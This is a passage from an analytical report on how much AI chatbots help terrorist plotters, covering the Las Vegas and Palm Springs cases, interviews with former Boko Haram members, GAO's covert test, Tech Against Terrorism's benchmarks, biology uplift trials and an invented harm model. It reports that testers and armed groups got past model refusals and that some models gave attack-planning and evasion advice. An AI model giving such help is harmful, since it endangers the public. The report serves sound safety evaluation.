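None of the collections can show that a plotter needed the AI. If 40% of young adults took most of their practical questions to a chatbot, and plotters resembled other young adults, about 40% of plotters would have asked one about their plans, even if the answers were worthless. That share will rise as chatbots become more popular. *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports Broekaert and Webber's finding that documented plots involving AI increased significantly during 2025, but some increase was likely whether or not the tools helped.

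Chatbots also keep a record of what people ask. Investigators can recover a conversation far more easily than they can show that someone read a manual in a library, so AI may look more important than older sources of the same information. To tell whether AI made a difference, we have to ask what each attacker could already do and what he would probably have done without it.

### The Las Vegas explosion

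On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old master sergeant in the US Army's special forces, parked a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself, and the explosive load in the vehicle went off. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Six days later, the Las Vegas police announced that he had used ChatGPT while preparing. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

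Police said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, firearms and where he could legally get supplies. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

He needed little help with the rest of the attack. He had joined the army in 2006, spent most of his career in the special forces and served in Afghanistan. He knew how to handle weapons and plan an operation, and he had money. He did not need an escape route because he meant to die.

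Livelsberger's questions suggest he lacked some specific knowledge about explosives. But an official from the federal agency that investigates bombings said the device was less sophisticated than he would have expected from someone with that military experience. Either ChatGPT did not fill the gaps in Livelsberger's knowledge, or he was not trying to kill many people. His notes support the second explanation, because he described the explosion as a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism. The FBI regarded it mainly as the suicide of a decorated veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder.

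Without a chatbot, he would probably have found the same facts through a search engine and gone ahead. ChatGPT may have saved him some hours of reading. Its uplift for the outcome, compared with public sources, was therefore close to 1, although nobody can rule out that quick answers kept him going when he might otherwise have stopped.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. He died, and four other people were hurt. He believed it was wrong to bring people into the world without their consent. The FBI called the bombing terrorism.

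Most of what the authorities have disclosed about his preparations comes from a criminal complaint against Daniel Park of Washington State, who shared his views. Federal prosecutors charged Park in June 2025 with providing material support to terrorists. He died in custody later that month, so no court tested the allegations.

According to the complaint, Bartkus used an AI chat application in January to research powerful explosions. Three days later Park arrived at his house and stayed for about two weeks, and they experimented in the garage. Park had also sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, and he paid for another 90 pounds shortly before the attack. Park had started buying the chemical in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

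Bartkus probably gained more from a chatbot than Livelsberger did, since he had no comparable training. But his partner, Park, also supplied materials and practised with him in person, and earlier attackers found in-person practice much more useful than written instructions. Bartkus then had more than three months to continue alone. Park's absence would have been much more likely to prevent the bombing than the chatbot's, because Park had been collecting the chemical for over two years by then, and the two men could have found written instructions elsewhere.

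This conclusion is less certain than the one about Las Vegas. The complaint gives the subject of Bartkus's research but not the full conversation, which might show that the application corrected a mistake he and Park would have missed. Nobody is known to have acted on either man's conversations before the attack, so using AI did not expose their plans.

### What former Boko Haram members described

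Boko Haram's members have had many chances to try out what a chatbot tells them, whereas Livelsberger and Bartkus each attacked once and died. The group has fought the Nigerian state for well over a decade, in a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people.

Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, had studied the group for almost ten years when she began asking about AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. Some had belonged to Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the faction aligned with IS, and others to its rival, JAS. She conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). Most of the AI use the former members described took place in 2024, when models were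 far weaker than today's.

Former members said that both factions used several of the best-known chatbots before, during and after operations. They described asking about captured military equipment, faulty weapons, explosives, logistics and tactics, and later about what had gone wrong. Some claimed that the advice led to more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One said that the group once lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an attack, and had learned from AI that 20 could sometimes be enough.

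Both factions also created specialised units to handle the questions. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts their size at five to 20 people. Members managed accounts and paid subscriptions, asked the models questions and passed the answers to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and sent their questions up the chain of command. From about 2023, operatives linked to IS supplied laptops and trained selected commanders, including 30 to 50 people at one session. The models sometimes refused to answer, but former members said that trained users could often get what they wanted anyway.

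In one episode, attackers who got an idea from a chatbot still struggled to carry it out. Trenches had stopped ISWAP fighters on motorcycles from reaching a Nigerian army base, so commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how riders might get across. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, records that 18 fighters reportedly died while practising and eight mastered the manoeuvre. A former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but in this case the group still had to learn by trial and error.

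The database's editors have provisionally matched the episode to a November 2024 assault on the town of Kukawa, in which fighters did cross trenches. If the match is correct, a press report from the time supports part of the story. The report does not confirm that a chatbot was involved, and its headline is about the army's "decisive defeat" of the attackers.

### How far to trust the interviews

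Juelich's study is the most direct evidence so far of an armed group using AI, but it relies on the memories of former members, who may exaggerate to seem important or to give a researcher something interesting. They may also credit AI with improvements that had other causes. The IS operatives who taught commanders to use chatbots could also have taught them tactics or bomb-making, and a group that had just lost 60 men might have tried smaller units without any advice.

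The 27 people interviewed had left the group, so they also may not be typical of those who stayed. Some may have known about the AI units only from the answers that came back. The accounts could still be true, and the interviewees described practical details such as subscriptions, rules about access and failed requests, which are less flattering than claims of victory. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) reports that Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover. His support would be stronger evidence if it came with data from captured devices or from the AI companies.

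According to HSToday, the study neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But one passage that ASIS International quotes says that several improvements together allowed complex operations, such as drone attacks on multiple sites, that no single improvement would have allowed. The interviews cannot establish this because they include no comparable group without AI.

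Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert who wants governments and companies to pool such information, told the Washington Examiner that Juelich's evidence is "not perfect" on its own. AI companies have user records, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers have interviews. Combining them could show whether a question to a chatbot came before a change on the battlefield.

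### Why a group may gain more than a novice

Even if Boko Haram's members overstated the benefits, an armed group is well placed to use advice, because it has the fighters, weapons and places to practise that a lone novice usually lacks.

A group can also report the result of an attack to a model and ask again before the next one, so it can correct mistakes that a lone attacker would not survive. It can reuse answers too. For example, an AI unit that has learned how to repair a captured weapon can teach every commander who has one.

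A small improvement for a group that already carries out many attacks can therefore add more deaths than a large improvement for lone plotters who usually fail. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year that kill five people each. If advice makes each attack 10% deadlier, 50 more people die. Now suppose that 100 lone plotters each have a 5% chance of completing an attack that would kill two people on average. They would kill about ten people in total, so advice that doubled their chance of success would add about ten deaths, a fifth as many as the group's advice added.

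The numbers are invented, and several things could reverse the result. An experienced group may already know most of what it could learn from a model, whereas a novice knows almost nothing. The army fighting the group can adapt to new tactics. The group's leaders may also be slow to use good advice, as Aum Shinrikyo's were, and Boko Haram's practice of sending questions up the chain of command could cause similar delays. The comparison is of total harm, so a single novice might still benefit more than a single fighter.

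An AI unit may also help a group survive the loss of its experts. Broekaert and Clarke write that IS's vehicle bombs became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers who made them had died. HSToday reports that Boko Haram's use of AI is more durable than any one member's knowledge because the group has AI units. A model could replace only the part of a dead engineer's knowledge that he could have written down.

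### What the sceptics get right

Many terrorism researchers accept that AI saves time on research, translation and propaganda, but find little evidence that terrorists can now do anything they could not do before. Attackers have been able to study targets online for years. They tend to choose cheap, reliable tools that are easy to use, while chatbots sometimes invent facts and leave records that the police can find.

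The sceptics also point out that after 2001, governments repeatedly warned that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction or launch devastating cyber-attacks. So far nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyber-attack to a terrorist organisation, while attackers have killed people with knives and vehicles. Preparing for imagined catastrophes takes money and attention away from preventing more common attacks.

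That history is a good reason to distrust predictions based only on what a technology could do. It is less useful as a guide to chatbots, because weapons of mass destruction are expensive and hard to make, while anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. If the sceptics are right about what terrorists like in a tool, terrorists should find AI appealing.

Broekaert and Clarke also argue from history, but reach a less comforting conclusion. They describe four phases in how armed groups adopt a new technology. Early experiments often fail, the group refines its methods, effective use rises sharply, and then governments respond. IS followed something like this path with drones and vehicle bombs. On this view, a group's early use of AI is clumsy because the group is new to it, so it is weak evidence of how well the group will do later. Broekaert and Clarke expect AI to make the worst scenarios more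 severe but the likelier ones only moderately so, and they add that small gains in efficiency can add up.

Juelich's interviews weaken two sceptical claims. The first is Thomas Hegghammer's suggestion, in a 2026 working paper, that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Former Boko Haram members described asking it about problems at every stage of an attack. The second is that religious groups would be wary of relying on a machine made by unbelievers. Some IS supporters did have such doubts about AI-generated newsreaders, but the people Juelich interviewed were enthusiastic.

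Broekaert and Clarke's account of how IS adopts technology also needs revising. They argue that supporters and fighters usually experiment first and that official propaganda endorses the results later. The first guidance they found from an IS branch appeared in the magazine *Voice of Khorasan* in June 2025. It called using AI a religious duty, a phrase the publishers soon retracted, and showed only a shallow understanding of the technology. But IS operatives had apparently been training ISWAP's commanders since 2023, so a group's magazine is evidently a poor guide to what it teaches in private.

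The sceptics' main claim, that AI has not given terrorists new capabilities, holds up better. Juelich's own description of AI as an "operational assistant" that improves existing capabilities is consistent with it. Adam Hadley, the founder of Tech Against Terrorism, similarly says in Thred's *terrorists are leveraging ai and its becoming harder to stay ahead* that terrorists use AI to speed up what they already do. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that European security services described the threat as persistent but not fundamentally different. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they would not cover any more recent change.

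But an attack can be deadlier without being new. If Boko Haram makes its usual bombs stronger and kills more people with them, the sceptics can correctly call that an efficiency gain, but the harm is just as real. Saving time matters less for lone attackers who, like Livelsberger, could have found the answers without a chatbot.

Broekaert and Clarke think more attackers inspired by IS will almost certainly ask chatbots for personalised advice. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone actors have already moved to AI, to a certain extent, for the support that virtual planners used to give. If chatbots only replaced those planners, the record of the planners' recruits suggests that most plots would kill nobody. Deaths would rise sharply only if chatbots gave better advice than most planners did, or if they helped people who would never have found a planner.

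## What tests of AI attack planning measure and leave out

Most tests so far have scored the quality of a chatbot's advice, which researchers can judge without anyone acting on it. In a few, researchers gave people a task and compared those who had AI with those who did not, which is the only way to measure how much AI improves people's performance.

### GAO's covert test

GAO ran the best-known test of the advice in spring 2026. After talking to experts, its investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to the scenarios, two platforms to each. The companies did not know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). All four platforms took some steps to block the investigators,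 such as refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time.

The title of GAO's report calls the results "viable attack plans". *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by "viable", GAO meant that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". However, GAO checked the information in the plans rather than people's ability to carry them out. Experts advised its investigators on which parts they could check safely. One expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

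GAO did not test every step, and some of the details it checked were wrong. One platform's map put roads in the wrong places. At another site, investigators found an obstacle that would have hindered an attacker, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

How much such errors matter depends on who is using the plan. An experienced person would notice a bad map and work round it, while a beginner might give up. Experts can also judge a plan to be more complete than it is, because they fill in the gaps without noticing. The bomb squad commander could say whether a device would work if somebody built it correctly, but a beginner might not be able to build it correctly, as the Khayat brothers' failure showed.

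GAO also ran the test only once on each platform, and Kevin Walsh, who directed the work, said the results were not "a statistically significant sample". If a skilled tester had only a 50% chance of getting a plan from each platform, four successes out of four would still happen one time in 16. The result is good evidence that skilled testers could often get a plan in spring 2026, but it can't show how often, or which platform was safest.

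An ordinary user might have found it harder to get harmful answers. Walsh said that GAO had discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, whose representatives classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. By that count, few answers could have been harmful, yet GAO got what it wanted. If 2% of 300 answers were harmful, that would be six, which may be enough. But GAO's investigators were paid to keep trying, and they did not have to fear arrest if a company suspended their account. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

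GAO's test had no comparison group. GAO says the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months, but "weeks or months" is an estimate, because nobody tried to write the same plans with a search engine. The time saved could matter to someone who would have lost interest after a week of reading. It would do less to keep a plot secret, because reading at home is among the hardest stages for other people to notice.

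GAO concluded that it could have caused grave harm "had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans". Carrying them out would have taken skill, nerve and luck in avoiding detection, none of which the test examined. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, went further and said it was a question of "when — not if" someone would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. She may be right, but the test can't support a forecast about attacks because it didn't measure how many people with a plan would manage to use it.

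### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models, and OpenAI told ABC News much the same about ChatGPT. The test may therefore understate how good current safeguards are, but if a newer model's safeguards fail, it will probably write a better attack plan.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, and said it designs its safeguards in layers on the assumption that any single one can fail. But it said it could not verify GAO's findings and disputed the comparison between models. Its objection to the comparison is sound, since a platform that wrote a plan for one scenario may have done better or worse on the other. As for verification, ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, although it kept the prompts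 and the names of the platforms out of the published report. Outsiders therefore have to rely on GAO's account, which is a reasonable tradeoff for not publishing four attack plans.

### Scoring answers against a web search

Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark covers many more models and subjects than GAO did, but in much less depth. Its founder describes the July 2026 pilot in the journal CTC Sentinel (Hadley, 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). His team listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 of them, and graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, or about 90 per model. Each test was one question and one answer, with no second attempt after a refusal.

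To score uplift, the team used software to run equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Graders then judged how much the model's answer added to that. By this standard, a third of responses gave real help, 57% were outright refusals, and roughly one in ten engaged with the request but added little to a web search. In 15% of cases, the model's output included a warning that the request was dangerous, followed by an answer.

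This answers part of the objection that everything a chatbot knows is already online, because the search results are a control, which GAO's test lacked. But the benchmark only compares pieces of text. A real beginner might search less well than the software, in which case the benchmark understates uplift. Or a beginner might be unable to use either text, in which case the true uplift is close to 1 however good the chatbot's answer is.

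Hadley regards every figure in the pilot as a lower bound, because real users ask again when a model refuses. That is plausible for each model, but the choice of models also raised the average compliance rate. Two of the 27 models were versions whose safety training other people had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. The mix of questions matters even more. Each request came in three versions with the same technical content but different framing, and compliance ranged from 17% to 42% between them, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate.

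The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and about planning by AI agents. Developers seem to have concentrated on the most obviously dangerous technical knowledge. But if detection stops far more plots than lack of knowledge does, advice on staying hidden could be more harmful than advice on devices, provided that the advice on staying hidden works. The benchmark did not test whether it does.

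A second round in October 2026 covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Under this rule, a model with a 1% chance of fully answering each of 200 requests on such subjects would have an 87% chance of failing (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Strictness makes sense for a safety standard, because one answer may be all a plotter needs, but it means the share of models that fail can be much higher than the share of requests that succeed.

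The October sample also included modified models, and all those stripped of their safeguards failed. Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that one small model from Meta scored 97 with its safeguards and about three without them. Both versions contained roughly the same information, so the score mainly measures how much safeguards restrict a model's answers. A high score does not mean the model would plan poorly if its safeguards failed. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that extremist organisations use the modified models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

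Other testers have reported even higher rates of compliance. *Killer Apps*, a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that two chatbots assisted potential attackers in 100% and 97% of responses, according to ASIS. The report showed that a chatbot can produce the details of a plan within minutes. Imran Ahmed, the group's chief executive, said it showed that a user can move within minutes from a vague impulse to a detailed plan, but scoring the chatbots' responses can't show what happens to the user's impulse.

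Hadley makes a better case that scoring answers separately misses something important. He argues that critics of uplift imagine one decisive disclosure, when a model may help more by correcting misunderstandings and easing doubts over a long conversation. If so, a benchmark of single questions misses most of the effect, including any effect on the user's nerve. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, still being built, in which simulated users who are vulnerable to radicalisation hold whole conversations with a chatbot and graders score its replies. It should show whether chatbots encourage or challenge such users, but not how a real person would react.

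### Trials that compare people

In an uplift trial, researchers usually decide at random who gets AI and who gets only a search engine. The groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference in results is probably due to the AI. Most published trials concern biology, where governments and companies have worried most about catastrophic misuse.

In January 2024 the American research organisation RAND published an early study of this kind, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest. Twelve teams of three played attackers and had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts graded the plans, but nobody tried to carry them out. The plans scored poorly with or without AI, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically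 significant.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. The models dated from 2023, and GAO's experts judged plans from 2026 very differently, though those plans were for other kinds of attack. The study's 12 teams were also too few to detect anything but a large effect. Its design is now more useful than its findings, because it measured what AI added for teams that could already search the internet.

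Two trials published in 2026 gave beginners newer models and reached very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better still on their own, so some novices were not making full use of the advice they received.

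*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups attempted five tasks resembling the stages of a method for making viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

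The AI group did slightly better in other ways. It succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI may instead have lowered the chance of success.

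Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core sequence. If AI had doubled the true completion rate, a trial this small would probably have missed it. The trial does rule out a very large effect. If AI had made novices four times as likely to finish, as it made Zhang's novices four times as accurate, about 20 people in the AI group would have completed the sequence.

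The two trials used different people and tasks, but the contrast between their results fits Kenney's distinction between written knowledge and practical know-how. This is a reason not to convert a score for written answers directly into an estimate of harm. But the laboratory trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do today, because models have improved greatly since mid-2025 and people have had more practice using them. Laboratory biology also requires unusually delicate work, so written advice might help more with a simpler physical task.

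### What each test covers

The table compares the tests by the four requirements of an attack. "On paper" means that testers scored written advice on the subject and nobody acted on it.

| Test | Planning knowledge | Execution skill | Nerve | Avoiding detection | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2026 | Four full plans, partly checked | No | No | On paper | An estimate of weeks or months |
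| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Single answers | No | No | On paper | Web searches run by software |
| RAND, 2024 | Full plans by teams | No | No | On paper, at most | Teams with the internet |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Answers to biology problems | No | No | No | Novices with the internet |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Only through its effect on results | Yes, in a laboratory | No | No | Novices with the internet |

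Only one of the five tests required anyone to do something physical, and none measured nerve or whether a plotter would have escaped notice. These omissions are understandable, because researchers can grade a plan in an afternoon, whereas the laboratory trial took a summer, and no ethical study can ask people to attempt an attack. Planning knowledge is the one requirement for an attack that all five tests measure in some form, but real plots often fail for other reasons. Someone who read only these tests could easily conclude that a good plan is most of what an attack requires.

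The laboratory trial may also overstate what its novices could have done as plotters, because they worked openly with the right equipment and didn't have to hide purchases or worry about the police. On the other hand, a plotter might be more motivated than a volunteer.

### A harmless study of the whole task

A study could cover more of the process by giving novices a complete project with no violent purpose. For example, each novice might have to design a small light display for another volunteer, buy the parts on a budget, build it, and make it work at a fixed time on the first attempt, without the other volunteer finding out in advance. People who have studied real plots could help choose projects with a similar number of steps and a similar need for practice, without having to publish anything about the plots.

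Such a study could separate the effect of planning from that of skill. Half the participants would write their own plan with a search engine, and the other half would receive one from a professional. Within each half, some would carry out the plan themselves and others would hand it to a skilled technician. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | Novice carries out the plan | Technician carries out the plan |
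|---|---|---|
| Novice's own plan | 10% succeed | 40% succeed |
| Professional's plan | 15% succeed | 70% succeed |

In this example, a professional's plan makes a novice one and a half times as likely to succeed, while a technician's skill makes success four times as likely. The plan adds 30 percentage points to a technician's chance of success, but only five to a novice's. That would support the view that experienced groups gain more from good advice than lone beginners do.

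Another group of novices would use an AI model throughout. If 14% of them succeeded, the model would be providing nearly all the benefit of a professional's plan and little more. If 30% succeeded, it would also be making up for their lack of skill, and tests that score only plans would understate its effect.

Researchers could measure detection by telling the volunteers that someone was preparing a surprise for them, letting them ask around, and counting how many found out. If participants with an AI model asked friends and shopkeepers for less help and kept the secret more often, that would support GovAI's warning that AI could make plotters harder to notice. The support would be only indirect, because a friend who hears about a light display has no reason to call the police.

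An auditor could test the companies' side of detection more directly by repeating GAO's exercise with the agreement of a few senior people at each company. The staff who review worrying conversations would not know which accounts belonged to testers. The auditor would record how many of the testers' accounts the reviewers noticed, how quickly they noticed them, and how many they tried to refer to the police. The auditor would stop each referral before it was sent. Including accounts of people writing crime novels or venting anger would show how often reviewers suspect harmless users.

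Neither study would measure nerve. Researchers would also have to use a good deal of judgement to match the difficulty of the projects to that of real attacks, and critics could reasonably dispute the results for that reason. The most useful figure would probably be the relative value of planning and skill. If it stayed roughly the same across ten quite different projects, matching their difficulty exactly to real attacks would matter less.

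## Estimating the harm from a model that plans well

Even a precise figure for the relative value of planning and skill would not show how many people a model might harm. That also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, how many of them the police catch, and how many people die in each attack. One way to put these together is to follow a group of people from the first idea to a completed attack and ask what share gets past each stage:

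expected harm = N × a × u × k × s × H

N is the number of people who seriously consider an attack in a given period, and a is the share of them who prepare one. Of those, u is the share who stay undetected. Of the undetected, k is the share who have an adequate plan, meaning one that would work in competent hands, and s is the share of those with such a plan who complete the attack. H is the average harm per completed attack, for example in deaths. When people lose their nerve early, a is lower. When they lose it at the target, or lack skill or luck, s is lower.

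Kempkey and colleagues use a shorter version, in which harm is the attempt rate times the success rate times severity. Their success rate combines detection, planning and execution. Separating the three is useful because a model could improve a plotter's plan while making him easier to catch.

### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people consider an attack and one in ten goes ahead, which leaves 100. The police miss 40 of them. Of those 40, 32 (80%) have an adequate plan, and 40% of the 32 carry it out, which gives 12.8 completed attacks.

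If a model gave every plotter a perfect plan and changed nothing else, k would rise from 0.8 to 1 and there would be 16 attacks, 1.25 times as many. The headroom for planning is therefore 1.25. A requirement's headroom is the largest factor by which success could rise if that requirement were met perfectly and the others stayed the same, and it equals 1 divided by the current share.

| Factor | Share now | Attacks if the share were 1 | Headroom |
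|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead (a) | 0.1 | 128 | 10 |
| Staying undetected (u) | 0.4 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Adequate plan (k) | 0.8 | 16 | 1.25 |
| Execution (s) | 0.4 | 32 | 2.5 |

Headroom doesn't depend on how good the model is. Once a model can write an adequate plan for every plotter, a better model adds no more harm through k. The most important fact about planning help is therefore how many plotters lack an adequate plan today. If only 20% of plotters had one, headroom would be 5, because that share could rise at most fivefold.

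Nobody knows the value of k, but the records give a rough limit. In the data from Jensen and colleagues, if every failed attempt had succeeded, the number of completed attacks would have risen by only about a fifth. That limit applies to plots that left a record, many of them simple. It leaves out people who gave up because they could not think of a workable plan.

A model is also unlikely to change only one factor. The next table gives some other possibilities, with two deaths per attack unless stated.

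| What changes | a | u | k | s | Completed attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| Plans become perfect | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Plans become better but more elaborate | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| The same, with four deaths per attack | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 11.4 | 45.6 |
| More people go ahead | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 38.4 |

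In the third row, better planning reduces the number of attacks because elaborate preparation exposes plotters to discovery. A fall in u from 0.40 to about 0.34 would be enough to cancel the benefit of raising k to 0.95. But if the more elaborate attacks killed twice as many people, deaths in the third row would still rise by 78%, and someone who counted only attacks would wrongly conclude that the model had made the public safer.

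The last row has the most attacks, although nobody's plan has improved. A model that persuaded 50 more people to go ahead would add twice as many attacks as a model that gave perfect plans to the original 100.

### When the scarcest requirement decides

Multiplying the shares assumes that each applies equally to everyone who reaches that stage. A weakest-link model assumes instead that a plot gets only as far as its scarcest requirement allows. In the simplest version, the number of attacks is the number of people who go ahead times the smallest of u, k and s. That gives 100 × 0.4, or 40 attacks. Raising k from 0.8 to 1 leaves the total at 40, because better planning adds attacks only when planning is the scarcest requirement.

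The product model assumes that a plotter's chance of having a good plan is unrelated to his skill and secrecy. The weakest-link model assumes that the same people tend to have all three, so the 40 people who can stay hidden are the same 40 who can carry out an attack, and all of them already have adequate plans. The 20 people without a plan then also lack skill and secrecy, so giving them a plan changes nothing. This overlap seems plausible for lone plotters, since a careful and experienced person is likely to be better than average at all three.

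Planning help could also add more harm than the average over all plotters suggests. The militants in the Breaking Defense article who captured a weapon they could not operate had nearly everything except knowledge. Suppose that 80 of the 100 plotters have adequate plans, but only eight of the 16 with both skill and secrecy do. Perfect planning would then double the number of attacks, from eight to 16. To estimate headroom properly, a researcher would need to know how many otherwise capable plotters lack an adequate plan, which can't be calculated from the average.

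Many of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) preferred something closer to the product. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, because no single obstacle stops every attempt. Removing one makes less difference if the others are strong, and removing several at once multiplies the effect.

### When one factor changes another

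GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* concerns one of these connections. A model could reduce plotters' need for outside contacts. It could also make them harder to detect by giving good advice on avoiding capture, even if it didn't improve their technical skill. GovAI's researchers found past plots in which plotters became more skilled and others in which they became harder to detect. They also found that the police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, and they suspect that AI safety tests give too little weight to detection.

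The invented example supports them. If the police missed just ten more plotters in every hundred, raising u from 0.4 to 0.5, there would be 16 attacks, as many as with perfect planning. The proportional effect is larger where the police now catch nearly everyone, since a rise in u from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the number of attacks. The precedents show that plotters can become harder to detect in this way, but not how large a model's effect would be.

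Planning can also affect a, the share who go ahead, partly because it saves time. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend one month trying to build a biological weapon, about 32% would continue for three months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. These figures come from past cases and a survey of experts and forecasters, and Righetti checked them against how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. If these figures are right, advice that cut a year's project to three months would quadruple the number of people who finished it, even if no one became more determined. Advice that helped only people willing to work for a year would reach very few.

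People who go ahead only because of a model may also differ from those who would have done so anyway. The 19.2 attacks in the last row of the table assume that the extra 50 people are as capable as the first 100. If they were only half as likely to carry out a plan, they would add 3.2 attacks instead of 6.4, and the total would be 16.

Kempkey and colleagues chose not to model such interactions, and warn that their total could be too low or too high as a result. Separate estimates understate the total when effects reinforce each other, and may count effects twice when they share a cause, such as wider access to capable models.

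### A published estimate

Righetti has done this kind of calculation for one rare form of terrorism, in which one to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside one, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

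Righetti then asks what would change if AI enabled another 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year. Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, gave somewhat lower estimates; their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

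Most of the added risk comes from people without doctorates, because there are many more of them. Righetti estimates that there are about 20 million science and engineering graduates with enough money, compared with 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in biology. In the summary estimates, more people acquire laboratory skill and more of them try, but the share who overcome practical obstacles such as detection stays the same. So even in this calculation, which includes help with planning, most of the increase comes from other factors.

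The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%. The central estimate relies on a guess that between one in 50 million and one in three million people of each type would try in a given year. If that guess is ten times too high, the central estimate will also be ten times too high. The ten-point rise in laboratory success is also an assumption. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such gain with models from mid-2025, although newer models might help more.

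### Rare attacks with very high tolls

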